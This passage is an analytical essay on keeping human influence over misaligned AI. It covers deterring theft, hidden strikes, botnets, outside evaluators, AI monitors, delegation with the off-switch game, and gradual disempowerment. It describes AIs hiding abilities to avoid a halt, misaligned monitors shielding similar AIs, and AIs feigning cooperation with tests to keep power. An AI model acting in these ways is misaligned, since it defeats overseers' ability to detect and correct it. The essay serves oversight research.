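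The harm from a delay depends on the method. Suppose a misaligned AI finds a way to grow 5 percentage points a year faster, and people adopt it three years later. The AI's share rises from 1% to about 1.2% and stays there. If the method disables everyone else, people won't have three years to adopt it.

People may also copy only what they can measure. The sign of this would be good results that don't last, such as sales that rise while fewer customers come back.

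### Stopping

Christiano remarks that a majority can simply stop a minority. To do that, people would have to notice the harmful activity, work out who is behind it and act in time, but they wouldn't have to find a matching plan or judge whether a complicated plan serves them.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to think the threat of punishment could be enough to deter theft. In its basic model, a misaligned AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Buying is worth *E* to the AI, an unpunished theft is worth *S*, and the AI loses *P* if a theft is punished. Because *S* is larger than *E*, the AI would prefer to steal if it could avoid punishment. But if people would rather punish a theft than tolerate it, the AI does better by buying.

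In this model, people see every theft. If they see only a fraction *q*, the AI gains on average by stealing when

*q < (S − E) / (S + P)*

With *S* = 10, *E* = 4 and *P* = 8, people must notice more than a third of thefts to deter the AI.

Thompson also argues that an AI too strong to punish might still hold back. It might have to compete with other AIs for what humans produce, or want humans to stay productive so that it can keep taking a share of their output. This is a reason to doubt that misalignment always ends in catastrophe, but it doesn't support the 99% figure, because even an AI that buys all its zinc honestly can grow faster than people if it knows better than they do which mines will matter.

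#### A strike before anyone knows

Another commenter thought Christiano's 1%/99% example left out the most obvious plan for a small hostile group: hide, then destroy everyone else in a single strike. The commenter believed current technology favours attackers so heavily that a group with a powerful AI and even 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win. The majority could strike first only if it knew the group existed.

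A reader replied that Christiano had discussed such cases, for instance under human fragility and recklessness. The commenter still thought the example's assumption that neither side can eliminate the other should have been stated from the start.

The 0.25% figure is a guess, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If a hidden group has a one-in-five chance of a successful strike, people's expected share falls from 99% to about 79%, however well they compete in other ways. Searching for better ways to make money doesn't prevent a strike, so stopping and revealing have to come first wherever one is possible.

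Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a less extreme warning in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he forecast that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet is a good example of computing power that is hard to see and switch off.

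#### Building defences first

Kosoy hoped for a period without dangerous misaligned AIs. People could use that period to build defences, so they wouldn't have to catch a hidden attacker at the last moment. But they would still have to know that no dangerous system was already running, and in 2026 developers sometimes took weeks to notice what agents were doing on their own computers.

Slowing AI development could make such a period longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that would control the pace of progress and prevent AI from improving itself without limits. A general slowdown also narrows the growth gap. If everyone's growth rate halves, a gap of 5 percentage points becomes 2.5, and the AI needs 184 years instead of 92 to reach a half share. But if only careful developers slow down, the gap widens.

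#### When to halt an AI

Mohseni advises against halting an AI based on its capability alone, because every capable AI would then have a reason to look weak. An AI would have more reason to be open if a high test score could lead to closer supervision instead of a halt. If AIs consistently do better at work than in tests, the rule may be encouraging them to hide their abilities.

People also need some way to enforce a halt, such as cutting off an AI's supply of chips. Mohseni points out that only whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere has this power. The AI can turn to another supplier if several groups sell the same chips. A small group that controls all the chips may be able to stop the AI, but everyone else then depends on how that group treats them. Mohseni therefore recommends asking who benefits from control of computing, as well as whether it makes AI safer.

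### Revealing

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to let outsiders see more of what happens inside AI companies.

Under Amodei's September proposal, each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" but didn't commit to a specific policy. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

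These evaluators would be most useful for exposing influence over how later AI systems are trained, since much of the evidence is in a company's data, code and logs. They could also shorten the delay between a company learning of an incident and anyone else hearing about it. They would be much less useful for detecting an AI's effect on its users' opinions or on a company's standing with its allies. They might also see a change to the training data without knowing what it will do, as when training on number sequences gave a model a preference for owls.

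How much access companies should give evaluators is already disputed. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies deserved praise for letting evaluators in but weren't giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If this one commentator is right, hidden influence could continue wherever evaluators lack access.

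Legal requirements would make it harder for a company to stop cooperating. Illinois's SB 315 is due to require audits from 2028. It is one of several state transparency bills that Anthropic has backed, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

Auditors could compare a company's public statements with its records, so they might expose incidents it knew about but hadn't reported. They are less likely to find influence that leaves no record or that nobody considers an incident. Mowshowitz also worries that companies will write risk reports to satisfy auditors. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and has a separate one of its own.

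Federal law could still override state requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because it would have replaced a lot of state law. In his November essay, Amodei said a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Finding a problem also does little good if nobody has to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that would require a federal evaluation before a model's release but would not let the evaluator block the release. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Decoder reports that Amodei called in June for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Such an agency would need expert staff, but Fortune (2026) published an argument that most experts on the safety of the most advanced models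 still work for the companies that build them.

The third measure is the White House accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei thinks its steps are similar to his own, so it might expose the same channels inside companies. But it is voluntary, and a company could limit what its auditor sees in the areas where findings would embarrass it most.

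All these measures will probably rely on AI, because people can't read billions of training and test runs. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they monitor, since misaligned monitors may not report others like themselves. An outside evaluator who searches a company's logs with the company's own model would therefore be less independent than they appear.

Who finds incidents first is a better test of the monitoring than how many are reported. If victims and outside researchers keep finding them first, as Hugging Face did in July, the evaluators are looking in the wrong places or don't have enough access.

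### Delegating

Even with better monitoring, people won't know what every strategic position is worth. Competition may then force them to let an AI act on its own judgement, as in Wei Dai's chess example. Delegating also requires the least from people, because they have to trust the AI but don't have to see, verify or reward each source of influence.

The drawback is that people may lose the chance to correct a mistake. In an earlier model, the off-switch game, a well-meaning AI that is unsure what a rational human wants always lets the human decide whether to switch it off. But the human in that game knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies what happens when each knows something the other doesn't.

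In one of their examples, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI writes either legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows the version and only the AI knows the type of code. They share the same payoff, which is zero if nobody runs the code:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
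|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a person with version 1.0 says no, because the code would lose 1 on average. A person with version 2.0 says yes and gains 2 on average. The overall average is therefore 1.

They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A person who is asked then knows the code is modern, and refuses only if they have version 1.0. This raises the average to 1.75. So an AI that wants exactly what the person wants can still do best by sometimes not giving them a chance to stop it.

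If the AI could first tell the person which type of code it had written, the person could make every decision and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that can tell a rational human everything it has observed can always leave the decision to that human without losing anything. Getting AIs to report what they know could therefore make delegation unnecessary.

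Telling people only a little more can have the opposite effect. In a variation with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit, the AI should always ask. If the person can see the full version number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the AI send a limited message can also make it ask less often.

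The game has only one round, there is no penalty for asking, and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what people want, so a higher payoff isn't always a good reason to give up the off switch. Outside the game, people can't assume that the AI shares their goals. A misaligned AI might also run the code without asking, and the person couldn't tell from that act alone whether the AI was aligned.

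Whether people should give up some control depends on how much keeping it slows their growth. Suppose that checking every plan creates a growth gap of 5 percentage points a year, so that people's share falls to 89% after 50 years. Delegating would keep it at 99% if their AI is aligned and reduce it to nothing if it isn't. Delegating therefore gives people a larger expected share only if the chance of misalignment is below about 10%. With a gap of 2 points, that threshold falls to 1.7%. With a gap of 20 points, people who check every plan lose almost everything anyway, so Dai's argument is very strong.

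They can also delegate later. Waiting ten years with a 5-point gap reduces their share by only about 0.6 percentage points. If ten years of research would lower the chance of misalignment by more than that, they should wait. This assumes that the gap stays the same and that nobody can win outright in the meantime.

Failed delegation may produce no warning signs, because the AI's own reports could look excellent. To check, people could regularly ask for some resources back or tell the AI to follow a plan it had advised against. They would learn more from resistance than from cooperation, since a misaligned AI might cooperate with small tests to keep its larger role.

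### Losing influence when no AI seeks it

Even a perfect system for catching power-seeking AIs might not protect people's influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence even if each AI does what its users ask.

They point out that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. In the US, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. States depend on citizens for taxes, and on human soldiers and police who can refuse orders. If AI does this work, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. A company that keeps strict human oversight may also lose to competitors that don't, which is similar to Dai's argument about delegation.

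Stopping a misaligned AI wouldn't help much in such a case, because the loss would come from many ordinary decisions. A company would replace some workers, a ministry would ask an AI to draft a law, and neither would be trying to take power. Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have more money but would depend more on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

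The argument is strongest for influence that people have because others need them. In the 1%/99% case, people own 99% of all resources, and they wouldn't lose those resources just by losing their jobs. But ownership is unequal, so people as a group could keep 99% while most individuals lost nearly all their influence. Kulveit and colleagues don't show how quickly this would happen, and they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

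To make the loss more visible, they suggest that governments could track how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and the share of major company decisions made mainly by AIs. These figures could show that people were losing influence even if evaluators found no misbehaving AI, though they wouldn't identify a culprit.

### Matching the response to the influence

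| Can people see it growing? | Can they verify its value? | Can they reward an AI for building it? | What to try first | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, such as money | Yes | Yes | Copy | Others' visible wealth keeps growing faster |
| Yes, such as maintainable code | Slowly, through experts | Only through stand-ins | Copy, with expert review and weaker rewards for the stand-ins | Scores rise but the results don't last |
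| Yes, such as changes to AI training | No | No | Reveal more, and delegate only what people can take back | The AI resists when people take something back |
| No, such as a botnet | No | No | Reveal, then stop | Victims or outsiders find it first |
| Only as a trend, such as the loss of human roles | Partly | No | Track the trend and change the rules that drive it | AIs make more of the major decisions although nobody finds misconduct |
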